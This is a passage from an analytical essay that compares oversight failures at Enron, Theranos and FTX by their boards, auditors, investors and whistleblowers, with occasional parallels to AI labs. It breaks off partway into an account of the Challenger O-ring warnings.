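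Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, so it was auditing arrangements it had helped to design. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron account at Enron's request. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known auditors to admit that they were too close to management, he said no: "They would not last very long if they did that." He understood the auditors' incentives, but his committee still relied on their assurances.

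### The Watkins letter

Skilling resigned in August 2001, after six months as chief executive. The next day, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" that accounting scandals would make the company implode. She named the Raptors and explained that their value came from Enron's own stock, a fact readers could not have worked out from the published accounts. She added that Andersen's approval would not protect Enron if the details came out. On 20 August she telephoned someone at Andersen, who passed her concerns to the senior managers on the Enron account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*.

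A member of Congress said at a U.S. House hearing that two other senior officials, Jordan Mintz and Jeffrey McMahon, had also feared that something was badly wrong but could not establish how far it went. In March 2001, Mintz, a company lawyer, had sent a memo calling for stricter checks on LJM to the two executives who were already supposed to be checking it.

Enron asked Vinson & Elkins, its main outside law firm, to investigate Watkins's letter. The finance committee had relied on the same firm to review LJM2's offer to investors, so the lawyers were partly checking their own work. Enron and the firm also agreed that the inquiry would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice, which was Watkins's main complaint. In their findings, which Baird and Picker also reprint, the lawyers noted that the board had approved LJM.

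On 8 October, the lawyers told the board that an anonymous employee had raised concerns and that they had found nothing worth investigating further. The directors recalled that nobody mentioned the Raptors in connection with the letter. No director asked to read it or asked who had written it. At the same meeting, the directors learned that closing the Raptors would cost about $800 million, but most left thinking Enron was still on track. Eight days later, the company announced its losses, along with a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity that the directors said nobody had mentioned to them.

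Watkins wrote too late to prevent the losses, most of which Enron had already suffered. But a proper inquiry in August could have warned people who were still buying the shares.

### Which explanation fits each red flag

An appendix to the Senate report lists more than a dozen red flags. The table gives the most important ones, each with the explanation that seems to fit it best.

| Date | What the directors heard | What they did | Likeliest explanation |
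|---|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | Andersen rated Enron's accounting issues high-risk | Asked for no second opinion | Knowing acceptance of a risk that Andersen's comfort made seem small |
| June 1999 to October 2000 | Fastow would run partnerships that dealt with Enron | Approved three of them | Knowing acceptance of risk |
| May 2000 | The Raptor hedge would transfer no economic risk | Approved it | Knowing acceptance by some directors, lack of understanding by others |
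| May 2000 | LJM2 had brought in $2 billion for three hours' work a week | Did not ask how | Motivated blindness |
| October 2000 | $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was off its books | Raised no objection | Knowing acceptance of risk |
| October 2000 | They needed to find out what LJM paid Fastow | Let the request lapse for a year | Lack of information, by choice (wilful ignorance) |
| April 2001 | 64% of the investment portfolio was "troubled" or below expectations | Did not change course | Motivated blindness |
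| October 2001 | An anonymous employee had complained | Did not ask to see the letter | Concealment by managers, made easier by wilful ignorance |

Silence is missing from the last column because it fits the auditors better than the directors. The two entries for motivated blindness are the least certain, since they depend on what the directors were thinking. Blake saw the $2 billion figure and took it as proof of LJM's value. People in the experiments treated evidence that favoured their own side the same way, but Blake may simply have trusted his colleagues.

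The most common verdict is that the directors knowingly accepted the risks, though they did not knowingly accept fraud. They knew that the accounting was aggressive and that Fastow had a conflict of interest, but they thought experts had both under control. More information about the same risks might not have changed their minds. They needed someone to argue that the risks were unacceptable.

### Why a qualified board failed

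Critics at the time blamed the directors' financial ties to Enron. Most of the outside directors had such ties. In 2000, the company paid one director, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting. It paid another, Lord Wakeham, $72,000, although he sat on the audit committee. Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a Texas cancer centre that LeMaistre and another director had both led. Winokur sat on the board of a company that sold equipment to Enron.

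These ties may have mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation. Jaedicke and Blake are not on the Senate's list of directors with ties, and they were no more sceptical than the others. Wakeham, who had a consulting contract, was the only director who recalled worrying that Andersen might be too close to management. The board's votes were nearly always unanimous, and directors could remember only two dissents in many years. Finding out whether boards with fewer ties do better on average would require statistics from many companies.

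All the directors had a financial interest in the share price, because much of their pay was in stock and options. Enron valued that pay at about $350,000 each for 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies. The experiments on company valuations suggest that loyalty can bias people even without such pay. These directors admired Enron's managers, and several were personally close to Lay.

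The directors also had few ways to learn anything the managers did not want them to know. They routinely dealt with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not hold board meetings without management. Jaedicke was the only member of the audit committee who had ever contacted Andersen about Enron outside a formal meeting, and he rarely did. Committee meetings usually lasted an hour or two, so even an accounting professor had little chance to analyze a complicated deal.

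Several groups formally had to approve Fastow's partnerships, but in practice they relied on one another. Duncan disliked the plan but was willing to accept it if the board agreed. The directors took comfort from Andersen's acceptance, and the lawyers who looked into Watkins's complaint did not question Andersen's accounting and noted that the board had approved LJM.

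## Theranos: directors and investors who did not test the product

Enron's directors heard about many of their company's risks and accepted them. The directors of Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, seem to have heard much less, and few of them had the training to know what to ask. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. Investors valued the company at $9 billion at its peak in 2014, and it dissolved in 2018. One jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and another convicted her deputy and former romantic partner, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of defrauding investors and patients.

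An outsider could have checked several of the Theranos managers' lies with a phone call, so those lies do not excuse everyone else.

### What the machine could do

Most laboratories take blood from a vein and test it on large machines. Holmes said Theranos had a machine about the size of a desktop computer that could run hundreds of tests on a few drops from a fingertip, and do it faster, more cheaply and more accurately. In September 2013 the company began selling tests to the public at Walgreens pharmacies.

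According to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018), Theranos offered about 200 tests but never ran more than 12 of them on its own machine, the Edison. The Edison was an older model that could perform only one type of chemistry on one sample at a time. Theranos ran another 50 or 60 tests on other manufacturers' machines, which it had modified to take small samples. It ran the rest on standard equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. Holmes showed visitors the Edison's intended successor, the miniLab, which never tested a patient's blood.

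The Edison was also unreliable. Laboratories check a machine by testing it on samples with known values. In October 2014, 29% of these quality-control checks on Theranos's machines gave results outside the company's own limits, according to Fortune's (2016) summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of a federal inspection. Managed Care's *Federal Report* (2016) adds that the Edison's vitamin D results differed from those of conventional machines by between 21% and 130%, though inspectors looked at only nine samples.

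Kingshuk Das, who became the laboratory's director in December 2015, told Holmes that the Edison was detecting a prostate protein in women. He judged the machine unsuitable for clinical use. In March 2016 Theranos voided every Edison patient result from 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 results, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Prosecutors wrote it to defend Holmes's conviction, so it is one-sided, but it cites trial testimony and company documents throughout.

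Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees American laboratories, concluded that Theranos had put patients in "immediate jeopardy". This was their most alarming finding, and CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) ties it to haematology, a kind of testing that Theranos's secret machine, the Edison, didn't do. Theranos was therefore running ordinary tests badly too, and a laboratory specialist could have noticed that without knowing anything about the Edison.

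The jury acquitted Holmes of the charges involving patients and could not agree on three of the investor charges, according to the appeals court's opinion upholding her convictions (Nguyen, 2025, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes*). The trial established that Holmes had deceived investors, but not that she had intended to cheat patients. She may have believed that the technology would soon work.

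### A board of statesmen

Theranos's directors included three former cabinet secretaries, two former senators and several retired senior officers, according to the business school IMD (2018). George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, were on the board. Two directors had medical backgrounds, but neither specialized in laboratory testing. Bill Frist had been a heart surgeon before he entered the Senate, and William Foege was an epidemiologist who had led the Centers for Disease Control. IMD speculates that such a board might have avoided discussing the technology at all, because groups tend to talk about what their members know.

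Of the Theranos directors, James Mattis, a retired general who later became defense secretary, has given the fullest public account of his experience. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts* summarises his testimony to the jury. While commanding American forces in the Middle East, he became interested in using the machine to treat the wounded, but he wanted the military to compare it with existing equipment first. "It needs to prove itself before it's brought in," he said. The military never made the comparison while he was in command.

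Mattis joined the board in 2013, after he retired, and invested about $85,000 of his own money. At the time, Holmes was his only source of information about the company. He believed that respected outsiders had validated the machine, and he did not recall anyone telling him that most tests ran on other companies' equipment. He agreed that he had no scientific, engineering or laboratory expertise.

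Mattis insisted on proof when the patients would be soldiers, but assumed it existed when they were Walgreens customers. He probably thought someone else had checked the machine. He doesn't seem to have cared less about the customers, since he testified that he would have supported a delay if he had known the machine was unproven. His pay might also have made him less curious. Theranos gave him stock options and $150,000 a year, according to Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*, although he said he had offered to serve for free. His account may be too kind to the board, because he had a reputation to protect and the prosecutors who called him wanted to show that Holmes had fooled her directors.

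At least one director asked whether Theranos was using its own machine, the Edison, for its blood tests, but he asked two years late. Richard Kovacevich, a former head of the bank Wells Fargo, wrote to Holmes and the rest of the board after an October 2015 *Wall Street Journal* article by John Carreyrou revealed how little the company used the machine. Holmes did not answer the question. She replied that Theranos was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework", according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. Kovacevich needed no scientific training to ask the question, but a laboratory expert would have had more reason to ask it before the launch and would have been harder to put off with jargon.

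By then the directors had little power over Holmes. Early in 2014 she persuaded the board and shareholders to create a class of shares that only she would own, with 100 votes each. The SEC says shareholders had a few days to consider the plan. Holmes owned just over half the company's shares, and the change gave her more than 99% of the votes, so she could replace any director who opposed her. Anthropic's founders also control a majority in most shareholder votes, but they cannot replace directors at will because a separate trust elects most of the board.

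An earlier board nearly removed Holmes, according to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018). In March 2008 two executives warned a director that her revenue forecasts had little basis. The directors believed the warning, decided to replace her as chief executive and called her in to tell her. Over about two hours she admitted mistakes, promised to change and talked them out of it. She later got rid of both executives.

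### What the investors checked

Between late 2013 and 2015 Theranos raised more than $700 million. It was privately held, so investors had no published accounts to study. They typically met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder of documents.

Both the demonstrations and the binders were deceptive. A visitor gave blood from a finger and believed the Theranos machine in the room was testing it. Nguyen explains that the machine was running a "null protocol", which did no analysis, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' equipment. The binders contained favourable reports with drug companies' logos, and Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added logos herself.

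One logo belonged to Pfizer, whose scientist Shane Weber had reviewed Theranos's work in 2008 and concluded that the system was not ready for clinical use, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Shane Weber*. Pfizer told Holmes that it had no foreseeable use for the machine. Two other drug companies, Schering-Plough and Celgene, also looked at Theranos and lost interest. But Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested in 2014, described the supposed Pfizer report as the most extensive evidence he had received that the technology was reliable. Anyone who asked Pfizer could have learned that it had not written the report.

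Partner Fund Management (PFM), a San Francisco investment firm, was more careful. It researched Theranos for two months before investing $96.1 million in February 2014, according to Fortune (2016). The firm sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions meant to leave no doubt about what the technology could do, and they answered that it had no limitations. PFM's managing partner also had his blood tested at Walgreens. Staff took the blood from his vein instead of his finger, but Holmes and Balwani assured him that a Theranos machine had still run the test.

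Google's venture capital fund ran the same check and did not invest. Its head, Bill Maris, told *Business Insider* in 2015 that the fund had considered Theranos more than once and could not work out what was behind the claims. It sent one of its life-science investors to Walgreens, where staff wanted a full blood draw instead of a finger prick. The fund treated this as evidence against the company, while PFM asked the company to explain it. Maris was speaking after the scandal broke, so he may have made the decision sound easier than it was.

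Theranos fooled some specialists as well as amateurs. PFM, for example, bought its shares through a fund devoted to health care. Specialist knowledge probably helps most when investors use it to run their own test.

Some investors had reasons not to look too closely. Lisa Peterson, who examined the deal for RDV, the investment office of the wealthy DeVos family, told the jury that RDV had been careful not to upset Holmes by going around her, because it might lose its invitation to invest. RDV therefore limited its own research, which comes close to wilful ignorance, though it had a reason to do this even without suspecting fraud.

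Investors were also reassured by one another and by Theranos's partners. They saw Walgreens's involvement as a sign that the technology was ready. Walgreens had received the report with the Pfizer logo. Theranos could also cite a review by Johns Hopkins University, but the reviewers relied on information from Theranos and never validated the machine. Each new partner made Theranos look more impressive, even though none of these investors, partners or reviewers had tested the machine properly.

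Walgreens eventually noticed from its own figures that the share of customers needing a vein draw never fell below 40%, though Theranos had promised less than 10%. In August 2014 Walgreens cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200, but Holmes went on showing investors projections based on 900. She also told PFM that Theranos had earned more than $200 million from military and drug-company work, when it had earned about $10 million. Audited accounts would probably have exposed that claim, and a frank conversation with Walgreens might have too.

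### What the laboratory staff saw

The people who worked with the machine noticed the problems early, and many of them spoke up. When Theranos launched its tests in September 2013, it had not validated any of them for patients on any version of its machine. Several scientists felt they had to resign before the launch. Holmes told one of them, Surekha Gangakhedkar, that she had made a promise to Walgreens and had little choice but to go ahead. Holmes knew about the risk and accepted it on behalf of patients who did not know about it, so motivated blindness does not explain her response to the lack of validation.

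Erika Cheung tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 until about April 2014. In testimony collected in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, she described repeated quality-control failures, colleagues removing data points by hand, and lab work that departed from the written procedures. She reported these problems to laboratory managers and company leaders, and once refused to run a hepatitis C sample on the Edison. Balwani challenged her qualifications and told her to process samples without question, and she left.

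Holmes's lawyers showed that Cheung, a junior employee, mostly ran experiments for others to analyse and did not know some of the relevant standards. She also agreed with them that unresolved quality-control failures stopped results from going to patients. But Cheung's worries were justified. Das, who had access to more of the data, later found several cases in which Theranos had reported results after the machine failed its checks.

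Her colleague Tyler Shultz, the grandson of the director George Shultz, wrote to Holmes with similar concerns in early 2014. He resigned after receiving a scornful reply from Balwani. By his own later account, he and Cheung, who had both worked in the laboratory, also told his grandfather that year that the machine was failing its checks, but George Shultz continued to trust Holmes. He liked her and had a stake in the company, which may have biased his judgement. He also had no technical basis for deciding who was right. A director who understood laboratories could have asked to see the quality-control records instead of having to choose whom to believe.

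Both employees went to regulators. Tyler Shultz wrote to New York State's laboratory officials under a false name, and they told him the practices he described would break the rules on accuracy testing. Cheung complained to CMS in 2015, and CMS described its inspection that autumn as partly a response to a complaint. Both also talked to Carreyrou. By May 2015 Balwani had guessed who Carreyrou's sources were, and Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. At her trial she conceded that the inspectors' report had vindicated Cheung and Shultz. Theranos voided the Edison's results about two years after their warnings.

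The law gave the laboratory's director a formal duty to notice such problems. Adam Rosendorff, who was director when the Walgreens tests began, repeatedly took his concerns to Holmes and Balwani. He resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Theranos then gave the formal responsibility to Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for the company in a year. Dhawan signed reports validating the Edison's tests without having seen the device run one, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Sunil Dhawan*. Another director, Lynette Sawyer, worked off-site and was unhappy with how little information she received, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Kingshuk Das*.

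Secrecy made it harder for the rest of the staff to combine what they knew. Carreyrou describes managers who discouraged chemists and engineers from sharing information, and areas that were closed to most employees. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin* shows that Edlin, who helped arrange demonstrations and worked on the military projects, had little technical knowledge and relied on the company's scientists. Holmes testified that the modifications to other companies' machines were trade secrets. Companies do have legitimate secrets, and AI labs have more than most, but restrictions that keep a discovery from competitors can also stop colleagues from noticing that they are seeing parts of the same problem.

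### What an expert director could have found

Much of what directors needed to know was in routine records or common knowledge among the staff. They could not have known about Holmes's private messages with Balwani, including one calling the laboratory a "disaster zone", and they could not easily have spotted a staged demonstration.

| Fact | When it was true | How a director could have found it |
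|---|---|---|
| Pfizer had not written or approved the report with its logo | From 2010 | Call Pfizer |
| Theranos had validated none of its machine's tests for patients | At the launch in September 2013 | Ask for the validation reports |
| The Edison ran no more than 12 of the 200-odd tests | From the launch until mid-2015 | Ask laboratory staff which machine ran which test |
| The laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison | Until 15 May 2014 | Read the procedure manual |
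| The Edison often failed its quality-control checks | From late 2013 or earlier | Read the records, or talk to Rosendorff, Cheung or Shultz |
| The laboratory's director was hardly ever there | After November 2014 | Ask to meet him at work |

Only the second, fourth and fifth of these checks require much knowledge of laboratories. An expert's main advantage would have been knowing that the records should exist and that their absence was serious. The director would also have needed to talk to staff without Holmes or Balwani in the room. Rosendorff, Cheung and Shultz were willing to confront their bosses, so they would probably have answered a director's questions.

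Holmes could have refused a director this access, and after early 2014 she had the votes to remove any director who insisted. But a refusal would have been a warning sign, and investors and Walgreens would have found it hard to ignore a well-known director resigning over it.

Das's experience gives some idea of how quickly an expert could have discovered the truth. He had held a similar post at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Theranos he could examine the laboratory's data. About three months after he started, the company voided all of the Edison's results. Inspectors had already found many of the problems, and Theranos had to answer them, so a director in 2013 would probably have taken longer. But Theranos tested patients' blood on the Edison for almost two years.

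## FTX: a company with almost no oversight to fail

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, barely had a board, whereas Theranos had a distinguished one that knew little about blood tests. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give most of his fortune to charity, and investors, employees and charities trusted him and checked very little. A jury convicted him in 2023 of defrauding FTX's customers, lenders and investors, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

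### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX.com opened in May 2019 as a website where people could buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. Bankman-Fried also owned 90% of Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies for its owners' profit. FTX was supposed to keep its customers' money safe and to treat Alameda like any other customer.

Instead, many customers who wanted to deposit dollars sent them to bank accounts belonging to Alameda or to a related shell company called North Dimension. FTX credited the customers' accounts, but Alameda had the cash.

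Alameda could also take money straight out of the exchange. FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and if a customer's losses nearly used up their deposit, the software automatically sold their holdings so that nobody else would bear the loss. FTX secretly exempted Alameda from this rule. Its code also gave Alameda "an effectively limitless ability to trade and withdraw assets", according to a company report quoted by The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. If Alameda had nothing in its account and withdrew $1 million, the account would show minus $1 million, and the money would come from other customers.

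Alameda lent some of its money to the people in charge. John Ray, who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive on the day FTX went bankrupt, summarised the September 2022 accounts in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022). They listed loans from Alameda of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token FTX had created, according to DW's *FTX new CEO says crypto platform's collapse 'unprecedented'*. Enron's Raptors had similarly depended on Enron's own shares. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced he would sell his FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX did not have it. The sentencing court put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion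 for Alameda's lenders.

### No internal audit and hardly any board

Ray had more than 40 years' experience with failing companies, including Enron after its bankruptcy. Six days after taking over FTX, he told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. He could not find a complete list of employees or an accurate list of bank accounts. Staff requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried often used apps that deleted messages automatically and encouraged employees to use them too, so few records of decisions survived.

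In April 2023 Ray's team filed a longer report on these failures. Bankman-Fried, Singh and another co-founder, Gary Wang, controlled almost everything, and board supervision was "effectively non-existent", according to The National's *FTX's collapse was caused by incompetence and greed, report says* (2023). The group also had no internal audit, a unit that checks a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. According to Daniel's *FTX execs ‘joked internally’ about losing track of millions in assets* (2023), 56 of the group's companies produced no financial statements. Another 35 used QuickBooks, accounting software for small businesses. In one message, Bankman-Fried called Alameda "hilariously beyond any threshold" at which an auditor could get even partway through an audit.

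Ray's team was trying to recover money from the former managers, so it had a reason to describe them harshly. But Bankman-Fried's own messages support the description, and it is easier to show that a department did not exist than to show what someone was thinking.

FTX employees who noticed a problem had hardly anybody above Bankman-Fried to write to, whereas Enron employees could at least have written to an outside director.

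### Complaints that FTX paid to settle

Some people complained anyway. The fullest account is *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), by a former prosecutor whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the investigations into FTX. He relied here on Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that worked for FTX's new management. The firm counted seven whistleblowers, six of them insiders and one an outside lawyer who had sued the company, and settlements of more than $25 million.

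| Who complained | What they alleged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of FTX.US, the American exchange | Market manipulation and insider trading | Received $1.8 million after less than two months in the job |
| Lawyer at Alameda | Poor governance, and handling customers' money without a licence | Lost the job within three months and received $2 million |
| Compliance employee at FTX.US | Weak controls against money laundering | Lost the job after three months and received about three years' salary |
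| Executive at FTX.US | FTX had misled regulators and investors | Was told to apologise to Bankman-Fried, resigned, and agreed a settlement worth more than $16 million |
| Fifth insider | Mixing of customers' money, and market manipulation | Settled after the bankruptcy |
| Sixth insider | Market manipulation and a concealed relationship with Alameda | Was offered $200,000, but had not settled when FTX collapsed |
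| Pavel Pogodin, outside lawyer | Money laundering and market manipulation | FTX paid more than $3 million to settle the case and hire him |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that FTX's lawyers had not properly investigated any of these claims. The first employee's settlement was worth nine years' pay at $200,000 a year. FTX also hired that employee's lawyers for more than $200,000 a month. Before the bankruptcy, the lawyers produced one three-page memo, which a non-lawyer had written. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Pogodin did any legal work for FTX after it hired him.

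Daniel Friedberg, Alameda's general counsel, handled most of the complaints. He was paying to end them while also serving as chief compliance officer of FTX.US, responsible for making sure that it followed the rules. FTX's new management sued him, and the case was still pending when Cleary reported. According to someone close to Friedberg, cited in ABI's *Senior Attorney Helped FTX Founder Misuse Customer Funds, Report Says*, he was cooperating with investigators and had not known that FTX was misusing customers' money.

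Brett Harrison, the president of FTX.US, also objected to how Bankman-Fried and Singh ran the company. Daniel reports that the company cut his bonus drastically and a senior lawyer told him to apologise to Bankman-Fried. Harrison refused and later resigned. Cleary does not name the executive with the $16 million settlement. The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024) reports that Harrison denied receiving that sum. Harrison said he had kept part of his equity and signed standard promises not to disparage the company or disclose its secrets. Some people leaving AI labs have signed similar promises.

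Most of the complaints were not about the theft of deposits, although the fifth insider alleged that FTX was mixing up customers' money. A serious investigation of any of the complaints might still have led to Alameda. There may also have been more than seven. FTX kept no record of complaints, so Quinn Emanuel searched for them in severance agreements, which would miss anyone who complained and left without one.

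### Lawyers and auditors who each saw a part

Quinn Emanuel identified 145 outside law firms that had worked for FTX, mostly on separate tasks. Only one, which Cleary calls Law Firm-1, had an overall view of FTX. It earned more than $22 million from FTX between 2018 and 2022. Joseph Bankman, Bankman-Fried's father and a Stanford law professor who advised FTX, had chosen the firm. Friedberg had been a partner there, and Can Sun, the general counsel of the company that ran FTX.com, had also come from there.

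The firm's lawyers were directly involved in loans to FTX's founders, settlements that silenced whistleblowers, and a backdated agreement meant to explain why Alameda held customers' cash, according to Quinn Emanuel. That does not prove they knew about the theft, and Quinn Emanuel was still investigating them in May 2024. But they were much better placed to ask about it than a firm FTX had hired for one small job.

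Two of FTX's lawyers, Ryne Miller of FTX.US and Sun, learned during the summer of 2022 that Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation. Miller had raised concerns about governance soon after he joined. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that he knew Alameda was spending customers' money. Sun testified that he did not know the exemption let Alameda withdraw that money until Singh told him on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy.

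Someone with no stake in FTX would have wanted to know what else the exemption allowed. Sun had bought a home in the Bahamas with loans funded by FTX, which gave him a reason not to ask. He may also have lacked the technical knowledge to see why the exemption mattered. Prosecutors had agreed not to charge Sun, so he had an interest in keeping their goodwill when he testified, but Quinn Emanuel's findings were consistent with his testimony.

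FTX's auditors also saw signs of the problem. Cleary reports that FTX.com's auditor identified the separation of customers' assets as a significant fraud risk but did not follow up many unusual transactions. To check a $1.2 billion debt that Alameda owed FTX.com, the auditor merely asked Bankman-Fried to confirm it. FTX.US's auditor planned four tests of the more than $200 million that the exchange owed customers but completed only one. In 2022 it drafted letters warning of "material weaknesses" in the company's controls, and FTX.US dismissed the auditor. Quinn Emanuel was considering claims against both auditors, so a court might have judged their work less severely.

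### What investors asked

About 600 outside investors owned shares in the company behind FTX.com, and as far as Ray knew, none held more than 2% of any part of the group. An investor with 2% has less reason to pay for a thorough investigation than one with 20%, and can easily assume that someone else has done it.

Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investment firms, invested about $214 million in FTX. When FTX collapsed, Sequoia wrote the investment down to zero and told its own investors that it had checked the company rigorously. In January 2023 Alfred Lin, the partner responsible, said that he and his colleagues had reviewed their work and would probably make the same investment again. He was more troubled that he had worked with Bankman-Fried for a year and a half after the investment without seeing the problem.

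Sequoia did not have a seat on FTX's board. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested about $278 million in FTX, testified at the trial that he had been concerned about the lack of a proper board and about FTX's ties to Alameda. Bankman-Fried resisted putting investors on the board but said he would appoint experienced people. He also assured Huang that Alameda got no special treatment. Paradigm had identified the two most important questions, but it relied on Bankman-Fried's answers when it invested.

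Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, spent about eight months examining FTX before investing $275 million. It studied the audited accounts and interviewed people who knew the company. An internal review later found no misconduct by the staff who had recommended the investment, but Temasek still cut their pay and its senior managers' pay. The pay cuts give staff a reason to examine companies more carefully, though they could also make staff reluctant to recommend any risky investment.

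FTX.com's accounts were audited, but by a firm Ray had never heard of. The firm's website said it was the first accounting firm to open a headquarters in a virtual world. Ray could find no audited accounts for Alameda.

Ray's list of the FTX group's investments includes Anthropic and Sequoia Capital, which had itself invested in FTX. Managing money for FTX gave Sequoia an extra reason to stay on good terms with the founder, though there is no evidence that this affected its judgement.

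### Charities with a reason to trust him

Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many people who work on AI safety belong to the movement. Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. In 2022, FTX's Future Fund announced that it hoped to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

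FTX had promised to give its foundation 1% of its revenue from fees. In practice the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, including some that mixed company money with customers' deposits. FTX's lawyers later contacted more than 300 non-profit organisations that had received over $200 million between them. By March 2024 the lawyers had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 organisations without going to court, according to Cleary.

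Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had repeatedly warned some leaders of the movement that he was dishonest and reckless. The warnings began in 2018, after a bitter dispute at Alameda in which much of its staff left. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and later advised the Future Fund, was among those warned. Alter reported that some of the leaders treated the dispute as an ordinary quarrel at a start-up.

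That conclusion was plausible. FTX did not yet exist in 2018, so nobody could have warned the leaders that it was stealing from customers, and plenty of honest founders have angry former colleagues. But the leaders also had a motive to believe it, because Bankman-Fried was becoming one of the movement's largest donors and looking into the accusations might have cost the movement a lot of money.

Most of them would not have kept the money for themselves, but that may have made the conflict of interest harder to notice. Someone who hopes a donor's fortune will pay for vaccines or safety research can see trusting the donor as part of doing good. Charity leaders, including the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, can therefore be biased without a personal stake, as the flat-fee agents in the valuation experiments were.

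Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. In December 2023 the charity announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud, but it did not publish the full report. The finding is evidence against complicity, but it does not explain why the earlier warnings had so little effect, or rule out a failure to look into the donor's conduct.

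### What outsiders could have found out

Defenders of the investors and charities argue that they could not have known about the theft. It was hidden in code that few people could read, and the managers lied about it. FTX's leaders misled their banks and auditors and signed false documents, according to the company report described in Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*. Ray believed that even some of FTX's senior executives did not know about the missing money. Asking for Alameda's balance sheet might not have helped either, since Bankman-Fried had a false one sent to its lenders.

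This is a good defence of outsiders' failure to discover the theft, but a much weaker defence of how little they demanded. FTX had no chief risk officer or chief internal auditor, according to Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange’s New Management*. Investors could have asked who held those jobs, or requested the minutes of the last board meeting, without reading any code.

The answers would not have proved fraud. Suppose that one young company in 100 is a fraud, that every fraudulent company lacks these controls, and that half the honest ones do too. An investor who learned that a company lacked them would have reason to raise their estimate of the chance of fraud only from 1% to about 2%. They could reasonably still think that Bankman-Fried was honest.

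Even an honest company that holds billions of dollars of other people's money needs controls, because it can lose the money by mistake. Without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, investors could have required a working board and an internal auditor before they invested, though Bankman-Fried might have refused and found the money elsewhere. Charities had less bargaining power because they were receiving large donations, but they could have asked for the same controls before tying their reputations and future budgets to him.

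## Missed safety warnings without fraud, and what case histories can prove

The managers of Enron, Theranos and FTX lied about their businesses, but an AI lab could miss a danger without anyone lying. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are closer comparisons. In both cases, people inside the organisation knew about a fault before it killed anyone, and most of them seem to have been honest.

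### Challenger and the O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the disaster to a failed seal in a joint of one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint between segments against the hot gas inside.

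Under the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still work, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. The damage recurred as the shuttle kept flying. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, engineers found soot that had leaked past the first ring. That summer Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, that ignoring the problem would end in an explosion.

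About 12 hours before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA managers on a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. A freezing night was forecast, and the engineers expected the joints to be more than 20°F colder than that. The NASA managers replied that the evidence was weak, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

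Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had agreed with his engineers but reversed his advice under pressure from NASA and his own bosses, according to the Online Ethics Center. The engineers still opposed the launch.

During the call, both sides compared flights on which the rings had suffered damage, and saw no clear link with temperature. Investigators later added the flights without damage:

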